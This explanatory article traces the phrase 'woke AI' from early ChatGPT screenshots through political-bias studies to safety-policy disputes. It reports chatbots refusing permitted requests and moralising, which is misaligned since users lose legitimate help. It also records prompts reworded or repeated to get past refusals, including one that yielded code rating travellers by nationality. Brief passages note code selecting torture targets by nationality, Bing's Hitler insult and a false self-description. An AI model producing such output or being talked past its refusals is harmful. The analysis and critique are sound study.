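# "Woke AI": where the phrase came from, how it spread and what it has meant

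## The ChatGPT screenshots that gave the phrase its first meaning

American conservatives and right-leaning technology investors applied the label "woke AI" to chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "Woke" began as Black American slang for alertness to racial injustice. Since about 2020 it has mostly been a conservative term of disapproval for progressive views on race, gender and identity. By the time people were applying it to software, the word had become "too subjective to be illuminating", as Levin wrote in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (2023).

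To make a chatbot, a company first trains a base model only to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The model picks up grammar, facts and prejudices from that text. The company then tunes it to hold a conversation and avoid harm, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The raters follow written rules that cover a few categories and some example requests, and the model generalises from their ratings to everything else that users type. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) compares the process to training a dog. Tuning also produces refusals, in which the model declines a request, often with a reason or a warning. A model can refuse requests that no rule mentions and that nobody at the company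 thought about.

### Two requests, one refusal

Complaints about ChatGPT's politics began within about a week of its release, though not yet under the name "woke AI". On 7 December Lownie (2022), an editor at the opinion site UnHerd, called the bot's claims to neutrality misleading. On 16 December Elon Musk tweeted about the danger of "training AI to be woke", which Fortune (2023) later quoted. On 20 December Brian Chau, a mathematician writing for UnHerd (2022), complained of "Left-wing bias".

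Both Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone 'Woke'* and USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) trace the accusation to a National Review article of January 2023, but it is slightly older. Musk's tweet came earlier, as did a post of 6 January, reprinted in Patterico's *Is ChatGPT Woke?* (2023), in which a user called ChatGPT "a woke technology" after it flagged his question. It is unclear who first used the exact phrase "woke AI", and it has not always been an insult. An undated essay at Closer to Truth uses it approvingly, in the older Black sense of "woke", to connect the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois with Google's chatbot LaMDA.

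The magazine did supply a method that anyone could copy. Nate Hochman, a staff writer, had seen a tweet of 10 January by Tim Meads of the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Meads had asked ChatGPT for a story in which Biden beats Trump in a debate, and then for one in which Trump beats Biden. Hochman started trying similar requests, and National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke* grew out of the results and was published within twelve days of the tweet.

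He asked for a story in which Trump beats Biden in 2020. ChatGPT refused under the heading "False Election Narrative Prohibited", explaining that the scenario had not occurred. When he asked for one in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump, it wrote about the country celebrating its first female president. It responded to a request for a story about Trump losing through voter fraud with a warning about undermining democracy, but wrote a long story in which voter suppression cost Stacey Abrams the 2018 Georgia governor's race. ChatGPT also declined to write about how Joe Biden is corrupt, saying he "is a public figure", but did write about how Donald Trump is corrupt.

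These are paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the person, party or group named. Because the task is the same in both, the argument goes, the name must explain why the model does one and declines the other. A reader who accepts this has found a double standard, and can easily go on to suppose that somebody put it there. Hochman's evidence was the unequal treatment, so he did not need the refused stories to be true, and he said plainly that not all of the ideas he tested were correct.

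His pairs are not equally well matched, though. In January 2023 many people still falsely believed that Trump had won in 2020, while hardly anyone thought Clinton had won in 2016. A rule against election misinformation would therefore block the Trump story and allow the Clinton one, even if it took no account of party. The Abrams pair is harder to excuse, since both requests were for a story in which foul play decided a real election. The corruption pair is the best test of the three because only the name changes.

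Other screenshots showed one request, with no second one for comparison. On 23 December 2022 Alex Epstein, who wrote the pro-fossil-fuel book *Fossil Future*, tweeted that ChatGPT now prohibited arguments for fossil fuels and that it "used to offer them". He had asked for ten paragraphs on using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness. Another user replied that ChatGPT had provided a case for continuing to use fossil fuels when asked, with points such as affordability and energy security, as the blog Chicago Boyz recorded. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tried a similar request and called the program a "woke parrot", according to dot.LA.

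The most widely shared pair of screenshots showed ChatGPT refusing to write a poem admiring Trump but writing one for Biden. People were posting the pair on 31 January 2023, and one such tweet, on 1 February, drew 29 million views, as Albergotti reported in *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* (2023). Musk called it a serious concern. On 5 February Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted an exchange in which he asked ChatGPT whether saying a racial slur would be acceptable if it stopped an atomic bomb from going off. ChatGPT answered that uttering a slur is "never morally acceptable", even in a hypothetical case, and advised considering the long-term impact of our actions, as Villarreal recounted in *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'* (2023).

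By February "woke" covered several independent complaints. The poems and the Hochman pairs were about unequal refusals. In the slur answer, ChatGPT took a position instead of refusing, and critics objected that only someone steeped in progressive etiquette would rank the two harms that way. Hochman objected similarly to its flat statement that transgender women are women. Much of the irritation was about tone. Henry Brechter, the managing editor of AllSides, a site that rates news outlets for bias, reported in *Biased AI?* that ChatGPT refused his request for the Trump poem and advised writing about "unity, kindness, and positivity" instead. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who is not a conservative, complained of the moralising in Why Evolution Is True's *ChatGPT is uber-woke* (2023).

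### Whether the pairs held up

On 22 January the blogger and lawyer who writes as Patterico repeated Hochman's pair of prompts about corruption word for word. ChatGPT refused both, with the same sentence about lacking evidence. It also refused his requests for a story in which Trump won in 2020 and one in which Clinton won in 2016. Patterico concluded that there was no real evidence of the kind conservatives had been citing, but allowed that OpenAI might have changed something after the article appeared.

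That allowance matters because a failed replication of this kind has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, or the answers may vary because a chatbot usually picks each word with some randomness, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The fossil-fuel request got inconsistent results. Fox News Digital put it to ChatGPT in December and received ten benefits of fossil fuels; when it asked again some weeks later, Fox News reported, the bot declined. The Chicago Boyz blogger typed Epstein's exact words a couple of days after Epstein did and got a decent essay. Chicago Boyz's *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels* describes how he tried again early in 2023 and got the refusal. He then asked what the best argument would be if someone else were to make one. ChatGPT listed ten points, though two of them were drawbacks or history, and closed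 with a reminder about sustainable energy.

The economist Tyler Cowen had recommended this sort of rewording in December, in Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?*, for anyone whose question the bot was dodging. The success of such rewording is evidence against a ban on the content, because a model that lists the arguments when asked indirectly has learned, fairly shallowly, to avoid a certain form of request.

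Fox could not reproduce one of the Daily Mail's examples, in which ChatGPT reportedly defined a woman by gender identity. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reports that ChatGPT instead answered "an adult human female" and added some remarks on culture.

Several people reproduced the poem pair. Brechter opened a new account on 31 January, immediately made the two requests, and got the refusal for Trump and the poem for Biden. Snopes, the fact-checking site, confirmed the pair the same day. Fox reproduced it in February, and a writer for The College Fix did so around March, getting the two answers less than a minute apart. In the one contrary report, *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi* (2023), Thapa wrote on 3 February that ChatGPT had already fixed the problem, but given the later reproductions, the fix was at best partial. ChatGPT also gave different reasons for refusing.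 In Brechter's test it cited Trump's "divisive and controversial actions or statements". It told the College Fix writer that it could not admire or criticise any political figure, but then wrote the Biden poem.

Other tests had similar results. James Joyner, a political scientist who had expected to dismiss the controversy, wrote in Outside the Beltway's *WokeGPT?* that he asked ChatGPT a question about women from the Daily Mail's list and got much the same refusal as the paper had. When he changed the question to be about men, he got a different kind of answer. The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, gave ChatGPT a summary of a television broadcast and added a line naming its source. ChatGPT replied that it had no record of Biden conveying the information when he was named as the source, but labelled the text "false and fabricated" when the named source was Trump.

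Selection is still a serious problem. Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, told Vice that the evidence was "anecdotal", because with so open-ended a system a person can pick the cases that confirm what they already believe. He is right about the screenshots as a whole, since people post the pairs that came out lopsided and matching refusals get no views. Nobody on either side counted how often the model treated one party worse over many runs, using a list of names fixed in advance. Brechter tried a few more names and found it hard to tell where the line fell. The independent repeats establish that in early 2023 ChatGPT often treated Trump less favourably than Biden when the request was otherwise the same, but not how general the pattern was.

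### From a double standard to a motive

Albergotti separated two allegations that the screenshots had combined. One was that OpenAI staff had deliberately installed the refusals, and the other was that they had programmed the remaining answers to lean left. People at the company told him there had never been any training or rule about avoiding Trump. Its researchers had noticed a category of "refusals" where the model should have answered, and they could not fully explain them. One guess was that raters had marked down incendiary answers of every kind, and because so much online abuse revolves around Trump, the model may have learned to treat his name as a warning sign.

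Levin expands on this. He argues that people on the far right show commitment by breaking taboos, so their slurs and threats appear alongside praise of Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites. Far-left writers are more guarded in public, and the few who call for violence don't also praise Joe Biden. He concludes that a model trained to avoid hateful text will become somewhat biased against ordinary conservative views, and much less against ordinary Democratic ones, even if its makers want neutrality. The mechanism is plausible, but Levin's main evidence for it is weak. It is a screenshot in which ChatGPT's stated reason for refusing the poem was that Trump was "widely associated with hate speech". A model produces such explanations by predicting text, as it does all its output, so they may have little to do with what happened in training.

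In December, Chau had pointed to a more mundane source of unevenness, OpenAI's content filter. It scored text from 0 to 1 for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, and flagged whatever passed a threshold. To train it, the company's researchers had written template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", which counted as hateful when the subject was a demographic group and safe when it was an object. Chau feared such a filter would also flag true statistics about groups. He looked into the researchers' backgrounds, found no overt partisans, and instead blamed discrimination law and outside organisations.

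Not everyone accepted the innocent explanation. The conservative commentator Alexander Zubatov, who had been testing ChatGPT since its release, told Albergotti that some of the disclaimers looked hard-coded and that someone had "their thumb on the scale". Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, conceded to USA Today that no AI system can be politically neutral, but said OpenAI had "overcorrected". Denton was probably closer to the truth. Companies remembered Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had coaxed into racist posts in 2016, and they tuned their own chatbots heavily to avoid a repeat. That choice had political effects, but it is quite different from a plan to favour Democrats.

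Matthew Gault, who wrote the Vice article, objected on different grounds, arguing that researchers had been documenting machine learning's bias against minorities for years. Facial recognition, for example, had led police to innocent Black men. He said conservatives had ignored this until a chatbot declined to criticise drag queen story hour, and that the refusals they now disliked came from efforts to fix that bias. The Daily Beast later gave a laboratory example in which a robot using OpenAI's image model CLIP picked Black men as "criminals" 10 per cent more often than white men.

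Hochman replied the same day in National Review. He wrote that Gault kept switching between scoffing at the idea of bias and admitting it existed. Hochman conceded that AI systems reflect their inputs and cannot be neutral on values, but he saw this as a reason to decide openly which values they should have. On the transgender question, he cited a Pew poll of May 2022 in which 60 per cent of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, up from 54 per cent in 2017.

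Hochman has the stronger argument on the narrow point. Bias against Black people in a face-matching system is not evidence about how a chatbot treats Republicans, and both biases can exist at once. Gault says developers block some outputs to protect minorities, which comes close to conceding that the blocks fall unevenly. Hochman's appeal to polls is weaker. Majority opinion is an odd standard for what a reference tool should assert, and it would commit him to answers he would not like on issues where most Americans side with progressives.

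Levin repeated some of the tests in June 2023 and published the results on 18 July in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute. ChatGPT, now running on the newer GPT-4, would praise Trump and even grudgingly list reasons why climate change might be a hoax. On open political questions it hedged "almost to a fault". It still leaned somewhat towards Democratic positions when users forced it to give one-word answers, but the lean was unstable. It agreed that women should have a right to abortion and, seconds later, that fetuses should have a right to life. Levin called the remaining skew very mild. His retest is good evidence that the most notorious refusals were not a fixed policy, but it does not refute the January and February results.

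### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI had responded publicly on 16 February 2023. It accepted that many of the complaints were valid, and that ChatGPT refused some requests it should grant and granted some it should refuse. It published part of its guidelines for raters, which told them not to favour any political group. OpenAI described biases that emerged despite the guidelines as "bugs, not features". It promised to give raters clearer instructions on bias and controversial figures, to share data on who the raters were, and to offer a version that users could adjust to their own values within limits.

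The guidelines had a section on "culture war" topics, including abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. According to Kopytoff's *'I can't answer that'* (2023), the model was to describe other people's viewpoints on sensitive subjects and avoid judging "one group as good or bad". In one example, which matched Epstein's complaint almost word for word, a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the model should provide it "without qualifiers".

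This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, since OpenAI's written instructions required the answer that ChatGPT had refused to give. It is not conclusive, because the company chose which part of the guidelines to release, and a neutral rule is little evidence of how raters applied it. The document was dated July 2022, but OpenAI had revised it in December, the month of Epstein's tweet, so the fossil-fuel example may have been there from the start or may have been added then to correct the refusal. ChatGPT was also not yet following the rule. When the blogger Tim Boucher tried the request a day after the guidelines came out, it still hedged, he wrote at timboucher.ca (2023).

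## Political tests as evidence that chatbots lean left

While conservatives were sharing screenshots, David Rozado, a researcher at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, was giving ChatGPT political quizzes. His results put a number on what had been an impression. Unlike the screenshots, the quizzes used questions that other people had written for human respondents, so nobody could accuse him of picking ones that made ChatGPT look bad.

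A political orientation test is a questionnaire that places the respondent on a left-right or similar scale. One of the most widely used, the Political Compass, has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one the respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then computes two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

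### From a question to a score

Rozado first gave the tests by hand, typing each question into ChatGPT, entering its replies in the online version of the test and noting the resulting political placement. He often added "please choose one of the following" before the options to push the system to take a stance, as he explained in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023). He automated the process for a later study, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). A script sent the model each test item in a new chat, with neutral opening and closing phrases picked at random from a list. A second model then matched each reply to one of the allowed answers.

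An invented example of an item is "Cities should limit how much landlords can raise the rent." The prompt opens with a phrase such as "Give your view of this statement", followed by the item and the four options, and ends with "I select the answer:". The model replies that it agrees, since tenants need some protection, and the second model records "agree". Without the closing words, the first model might well only list arguments for and against rent control.

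Suppose this quiz has ten items and gives two points for a strong answer and one for a mild answer, with left answers counted as negative and right answers as positive. The rent answer is worth −1. If the model gives mild left answers to seven items and mild right answers to three, it scores −4 on a scale from −20 to +20, and the quiz reports "left of centre". The score leaves out any arguments the model would have offered for the other side.

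### Four tests, then fifteen

Rozado published his first results in his newsletter on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, and then in the libertarian magazine Reason. Rozado (2022) reported in *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* that all four tests he used classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. The tests were the Political Compass, the Pew Research Political Typology Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Spectrum Quiz. ChatGPT's answers opposed the death penalty, favoured higher taxes on the rich and supported benefits for people who refuse to work. When he asked about its politics directly, it claimed to have none.

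He repeated the tests about two weeks later and wrote on 24 December that the answers had moved towards the centre on three of the four, though his 2023 paper says two. He tentatively praised the system for "striving for neutrality", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*. The conservative site Campus Reform titled its article *Research inconclusive on whether new chatbot is biased against conservatives*.

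The praise lasted only a few weeks. In January 2023 Rozado gave ChatGPT fifteen political tests, and fourteen placed it on the left. The exception, the Nolan Test, rated it a moderate. For the Pew test, one of the fourteen, he used ChatGPT's answers from December because the 9 January version refused some of the questions. He now described his December findings as preliminary and based on limited data.

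Others found a similar lean. German researchers gave ChatGPT 630 political statements from the Political Compass and two websites that match voters with parties, and described its ideology as pro-environmental and left-libertarian. Researchers at the think tank Brookings asked it their own questions in April 2023 and got consistent and often left-leaning answers on some issues. National Review also ran the Political Compass and called ChatGPT "basically Elizabeth Warren in HTML form".

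*Danger in the Machine* (2023), Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, added two experiments. He tested OpenAI's content filter, which Chau had worried about in December, by combining 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group. The filter scored insults to women as more hateful than the same insults to men, and insults to liberals as more hateful than the same insults to conservatives. The test was systematic, unlike the screenshots, but it measured the filter and not ChatGPT's own answers. The party gap was real but small, with the choice among four party labels accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The filter also gave little protection to the old and the poor, which progressive priorities alone would not explain.

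In the other experiment, he trained an OpenAI model on 578 right-leaning answers, plus machine-made rewordings of the questions. The computing cost less than $300. The model, which he named RightWingGPT, scored as right-leaning even on tests he had not used in training.

### Twenty-four models, and what might cause the lean

The 2024 study covered 24 conversational models from many companies. Rozado ran each of 11 tests ten times on every model. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social scale, which places them on the libertarian left. Most of the other tests gave similar results, and the Nolan Test was again the exception.

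Rozado also tested five base models, and their scores fell close to the centre. He called this part of his results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". The scores are weak evidence that the lean comes from tuning, because the base models often failed to answer the question and about 42 per cent of their replies were unusable. When Rozado checked a sample of the second model's readings, he agreed with 56 per cent of them for base models, against 93 per cent for conversational ones. Choosing answers at random also produces a score near the centre, so a model could score there because it was balanced or because it was confused.

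He later presented better evidence in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), for which he had models write policy proposals and comments on public figures. He measured whether the wording was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which way the proposals leaned, and how warmly the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Base models leaned left on all three measures, though less than conversational ones. The wording measure is the weakest, because phrases that Democrats favour, such as "domestic violence", may be more common in everyday English. Still, the training text most likely causes part of the lean, and tuning strengthens it.

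Rozado had suspected from the beginning that the training text contributed to the lean. Much of it comes from news organisations, universities and social media platforms, whose staff lean left. He also listed as possible causes the people who rate answers during tuning, who may not be representative, and the written rules they follow. OpenAI's published guidelines are neutrally worded, so slanted raters are a more likely cause than slanted rules. Other companies may also have copied ChatGPT's lean by tuning their models on text it wrote. Rozado told Kearns in an interview in *Q+A* that nobody outside OpenAI could know for sure.

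Any of these causes could make a chatbot lean left without anyone intending it. The 2024 paper cautions against treating its results as evidence that companies deliberately inject political preferences, and the fact that the lean appears across companies supports this caution. In Rozado's 2025 ranking, even Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was somewhat left of centre. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had similar preferences to American ones, according to a Bored Reading summary of one of Rozado's posts. A deliberate plan at OpenAI would not explain either case. RightWingGPT shows that a company could cheaply give a chatbot a political lean, which is a reason to want outside audits, but it does not show that any company has done so.

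The press treated this distinction unevenly. UnHerd called the answers "Left-liberal" and reported Rozado's explanation about training text, adding that the cause need not be a malevolent developer. NewsBusters' *BIAS CONFIRMED! New Study Shows that ChatGPT Is Undeniably Leftist* (2023) argued that because RightWingGPT existed, a neutral model must also be possible. It then asked whether owners and investors such as Microsoft wanted neutrality or a tool for "a Leftist agenda", which cannot be determined from Rozado's data.

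Neither article used the word "woke". Rozado didn't use it in his Reason article or in his 2023 and 2024 papers, where he wrote "left-leaning" and "left-of-center". People who cite him as proof of "woke AI" are adding the label themselves, and often a claim about motive too.

### Whether the tests measure anything

The most damaging criticism is that the tests force chatbots to choose from set answers. In August 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* in response to Motoki et al. (2023), which had found that ChatGPT's answers lined up with those of Democrats. Narayanan and Kapoor put the same 62 questions to ChatGPT and found that GPT-4 mostly declined to give opinions. Willison, summarising their critique, noted that open-ended questions were far more likely to get an unbiased answer.

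*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 62 political propositions. Without an instruction to choose an answer, three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave only one. In a sample of the invalid replies from all ten models, 63 per cent presented arguments for both sides. If a model takes a side only when told to choose, its choice is weak evidence of what an ordinary user will see.

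They then asked two models to write freely, for instance in a blog post, but still to take a clear stance. On roughly a third of the propositions, the models switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing, and they never switched the other way. About two-thirds of the changes on economic items were from left to right. So the multiple-choice format seems to have exaggerated these two models' leftward lean on economics, perhaps because it made them more likely to agree with any proposition.

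The wording of a prompt can also change a chatbot's answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when Röttger and colleagues asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Such small changes moved its overall placement by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's chart. They argued that results this unstable may not show a consistent political position.

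Rozado accepted the objection about forced choices but disputed that the results were unstable. His results leaned the same way across models, tests and repeats, with a median variation of about 8 per cent between repeats. His argument is stronger here, because even in the critics' own experiment both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every rewording. The direction of the lean is fairly reliable, at least for forced answers, but the distance from the centre is not, so a gap of a point or so in a single run isn't enough to rank two models.

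The tests themselves are another weak point. Several studies, including Rozado's, used quizzes from IDRlabs, a website that also offers a quiz matching people to Greek gods. Fifteen quizzes of this sort ask about many of the same issues, so their results are not independent. A model's placement also depends partly on who wrote the questions. The Nolan Test rated models as "moderate" that nearly every other quiz put on the left. A left-right quiz can also miss what is most distinctive about a model. Tyler Cowen, discussing Rozado's first results on Marginal Revolution, thought "pro-Western" was the more important description.

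The Political Compass's scoring formula is secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that one proposition, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, has no effect on either score. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores more than four points towards the authoritarian end without responding to the content. The zero point does not represent the average voter's position in any country, and the questions have barely changed since 2001. Researchers still use the test mainly because it is cheap to score. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which analysed millions of responses, gives the cost of open-ended answers as a reason.

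Finally, accuracy and neutrality can conflict. Rozado's rule is that a chatbot should state what the evidence supports, such as that vaccines do not cause autism, and stay neutral on questions of value, such as whether the death penalty is justified. The rule is sensible, but many test items involve both facts and values. Whether corporations exploit developing countries depends partly on facts about wages and partly on what counts as exploitation. Where the evidence favours one party's factual claims, an accurate model will score off-centre, and no one can tell from the score how much of the lean arose that way. UnHerd counted it as bias when ChatGPT said there was no evidence that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. That is a factual claim, and if it was overconfident, it should be criticised as inaccurate.

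### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Independent studies still find most models left of centre, though often by less than before. Gizmodo reported in early 2025 that researchers at Peking University and Renmin University had compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Political Compass. The newer versions had moved to the right but remained on the left overall. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark in which the AI-testing company Promptfoo used 2,500 political statements to test leading models. Every model scored left of centre, and Claude Opus 4 came closest to neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on Grok, with some evaluations placing it among the left-leaning majority and another finding it the only right-leaning model of eight.

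Debevc and colleagues ran the most careful of the recent studies, testing eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and option order. Averaging over these combinations cancels much of the noise that the critics had complained about, and most of the models still came out left and libertarian. The smallest model came out at the centre only because it barely responded to the content. When the researchers told models to answer as centrists, the answers stayed close to the default ones, so a model can lean left even when it is told to be centrist.

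The companies have mostly stopped using multiple-choice tests and now grade written answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A grading model marks each answer from 0 to 1 for faults such as giving personal opinions, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

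OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure could be low even if many political answers were biased. MRC Free Speech America (2025), which belongs to the same conservative media watchdog as NewsBusters, rejected the company's assurances, arguing in part that OpenAI had signed far more content deals with left-leaning news outlets than with right-leaning ones. Such deals are a possible cause of bias, but counting them doesn't measure bias in the answers.

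Anthropic published its own results in November 2025, as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", according to Fortune. The company's method uses paired prompts and checks whether the model helps both sides equally well. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that the company conceded there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". The choice of grader also affects the result. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user asked.

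These company figures are for models that newer ones have replaced. They don't contradict the independent studies, because a model that writes equally good essays for both parties can still pick the left-leaning option when a quiz forces it to choose, though the essays matter more to most users.

A chatbot's lean on a political test also may not carry over to other tasks. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to label the partisanship of news content. To check whether the model's reported liberal bias had distorted the labels, the study repeated the labelling with Grok, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models, which earlier studies had placed at different points on the political spectrum. All four agreed with human coders about as well as GPT-4o did.

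## How the phrase widened from slanted answers to safety tuning

In early 2023 most people who called ChatGPT woke were complaining about particular answers and refusals. By mid-2025 Trump supporters were increasingly saying that safety guardrails in general end up censoring conservative views (Connecticut Public, 2025). In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's AI adviser at the time, used "woke AI" to mean a kind of regulation. He accused the AI company Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" by supporting state laws (Fortune, 2026).

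### Safety as censorship

The argument behind this wider use is older than the phrase, which other people attached to it later. Marc Andreessen, who co-created an early web browser and now runs a large venture capital firm, posted about ChatGPT in its first days. On 2 December 2022 he predicted that AI would face far more "censorship pressure" than social media had. On 3 December he wrote "'AI regulation' = 'AI ethics' = 'AI safety' = 'AI censorship'". A day later he called search and social media "the opening skirmishes", according to Chicago Boyz. He did not use the word "woke" or accuse ChatGPT of leaning left in any of these posts. His claim, the broadest in the dispute, came before Rozado's first quiz results, which appeared on 5 December.

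The equation relies on an analogy with content moderation, the rules and staff that social media platforms use to remove or limit posts. Conservatives had long accused the platforms of using rules against hate speech and misinformation to silence them, and Andreessen expected AI companies to come under the same pressure. Two minutes after posting the equation, he argued in remarks quoted by The Intercept that AI is "a tool for use by people", so "Censoring AI = censoring people". If a word processor blocked certain opinions, for example, its maker would be restricting the writer. Musk seems to have held a similar view. According to a New York magazine article quoted by Pitt Cyber, he saw the people setting ChatGPT's limits as similar to Twitter's old Trust and Safety teams, which he had mostly gutted after buying the company.

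Content moderation and chatbot tuning both let a small staff set rules on contested subjects for a huge number of people, but the analogy is weaker when it comes to what the rules do. A moderator stops others from reading what a person has written, while a user whose chatbot refuses to write a poem can still write and post one. A platform can also leave posts alone, whereas a company tuning a chatbot has to make it respond somehow. Refusals are also easier to detect, because a platform can quietly show a post to fewer people, but a user sees a refusal and can repeat the request with a different name in it.

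Steven Piantadosi, who studies language and computation at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Intercept that he didn't think "censorship" applied to a computer program, and that there are plenty of programs nobody should want, such as ones that commit fraud or hold a computer to ransom. On 4 December he had posted code that ChatGPT wrote when he asked for a program to decide whether a person should be tortured. The code selected people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. The Intercept's reporter then got ChatGPT to write code that rated air travellers as security risks by nationality. ChatGPT sometimes refused the request as discriminatory, but wrote the code when the reporter repeated it.

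Piantadosi is right about the torture program, because stopping a chatbot from writing it doesn't silence anyone. His reply is less convincing for the Trump poem, which would have harmed no one, and the user had a reasonable complaint about unequal service. Equating the two cases is a mistake because it makes a fair objection to refusing the poem count against a rule about the torture program.

### Wokeness as lying

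Musk's December 2022 warning about woke training was a reply to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had complained that users coaxed racist and sexist answers out of the company's tools and then took offence at them. Musk defined "woke" as lying, writing that training AI to be "woke – in other words, lie – is deadly", as quoted by Prakash (2023) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'*. He also answered Epstein's fossil-fuel screenshot with a warning about the "great danger in training an AI to lie", according to The Daily Beast's *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*.

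In May 2026 Sacks said that if people teach an AI to lie, "the AI can lie to us about what it's doing", as Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'* reported. The argument is roughly that if raters approve of agreeable falsehoods, tuning teaches the model to produce them, and a more capable model might also misreport its own actions, so that nobody could supervise it properly. Safety researchers worry about much the same thing. But in Musk's version of the complaint, the tuning meant to make a model safe is the source of the danger, and unfairness to conservatives is no longer the main concern.

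The weak step in Musk's argument is "in other words", because a refusal isn't a false statement, and neither is a bad moral judgement like ChatGPT's answer about the racial slur. *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* (Perrigo, 2023) argued that he was conflating chatbots' tendency to state falsehoods with largely separate work on making them less racist and sexist. Some cases do fit Musk's definition, such as ChatGPT's false claim that it could not admire any political figure. But a model tuned to tell conservatives agreeable falsehoods would be just as dangerous, so his argument supports honesty in general and gives no reason to single out progressive falsehoods.

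### Rufo, "Based AI" and the group chats

Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for his campaign against critical race theory in schools, brought the phrase "woke AI" to his half-million Twitter followers in February 2023. President Biden had just issued an order calling for AI that "advances equity" and "prohibits algorithmic discrimination", and Rufo called this "a special mandate for woke AI". Algorithmic discrimination usually means unfair automated decisions, for instance about loans or jobs, so Rufo had extended the phrase from what chatbots say to rules about how any AI system treats people.

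The Washington Post's report on the controversy, *The right's new culture-war target* (Tiku and Oremus, 2023), opened with Rufo's post and also quoted Andreessen on censorship pressure. That argument had not originally used the word "woke", but it now appeared in a national newspaper under the heading "Woke AI". Flux (2023), a hostile critic of everyone involved, objected that the Post had treated Rufo as an honest broker. In 2021 Rufo had openly described his plan for the label "critical race theory", which was to put "all of the various cultural insanities under that brand category". This is good evidence that Rufo stretches labels on purpose, but it doesn't show that other people who used "woke AI" were insincere, and some of them had test results that others could reproduce.

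The claim about free speech also spread through conservative media. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of news coverage in six countries, found right-leaning outlets warning that government would "make AI woke" and so threaten free speech. Hansen (2026) examined Fox News's coverage of AI risks in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*.

Musk, meanwhile, used "based" as the opposite of "woke". The word is hip-hop slang that right-wing internet users adopted as praise for people who voice controversial opinions without fear. In February 2023, according to *'Based AI'* (Hetzner, 2023), Musk applied it to Microsoft's Bing chatbot after the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. The insult was the sort of output that safety tuning is meant to prevent, not a conservative opinion, so Musk was praising, perhaps jokingly, a lack of restraint.

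About a week later The Information, a technology news site, reported that Musk was recruiting researchers for a rival to OpenAI. On 28 February he posted a meme in which "Based AI" drives off both "Woke AI" and "Closed AI". Igor Babuschkin, a researcher he had reportedly approached, described a more modest project to improve models' reasoning and "factualness", and said Musk did not want a chatbot with fewer safety features than ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly agreed with the critics. "We made a mistake," he told Victor and McLaughlin in *OpenAI President on Musk Criticism*, meaning that the company had been too slow to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour. Musk announced his own company, xAI, that July.

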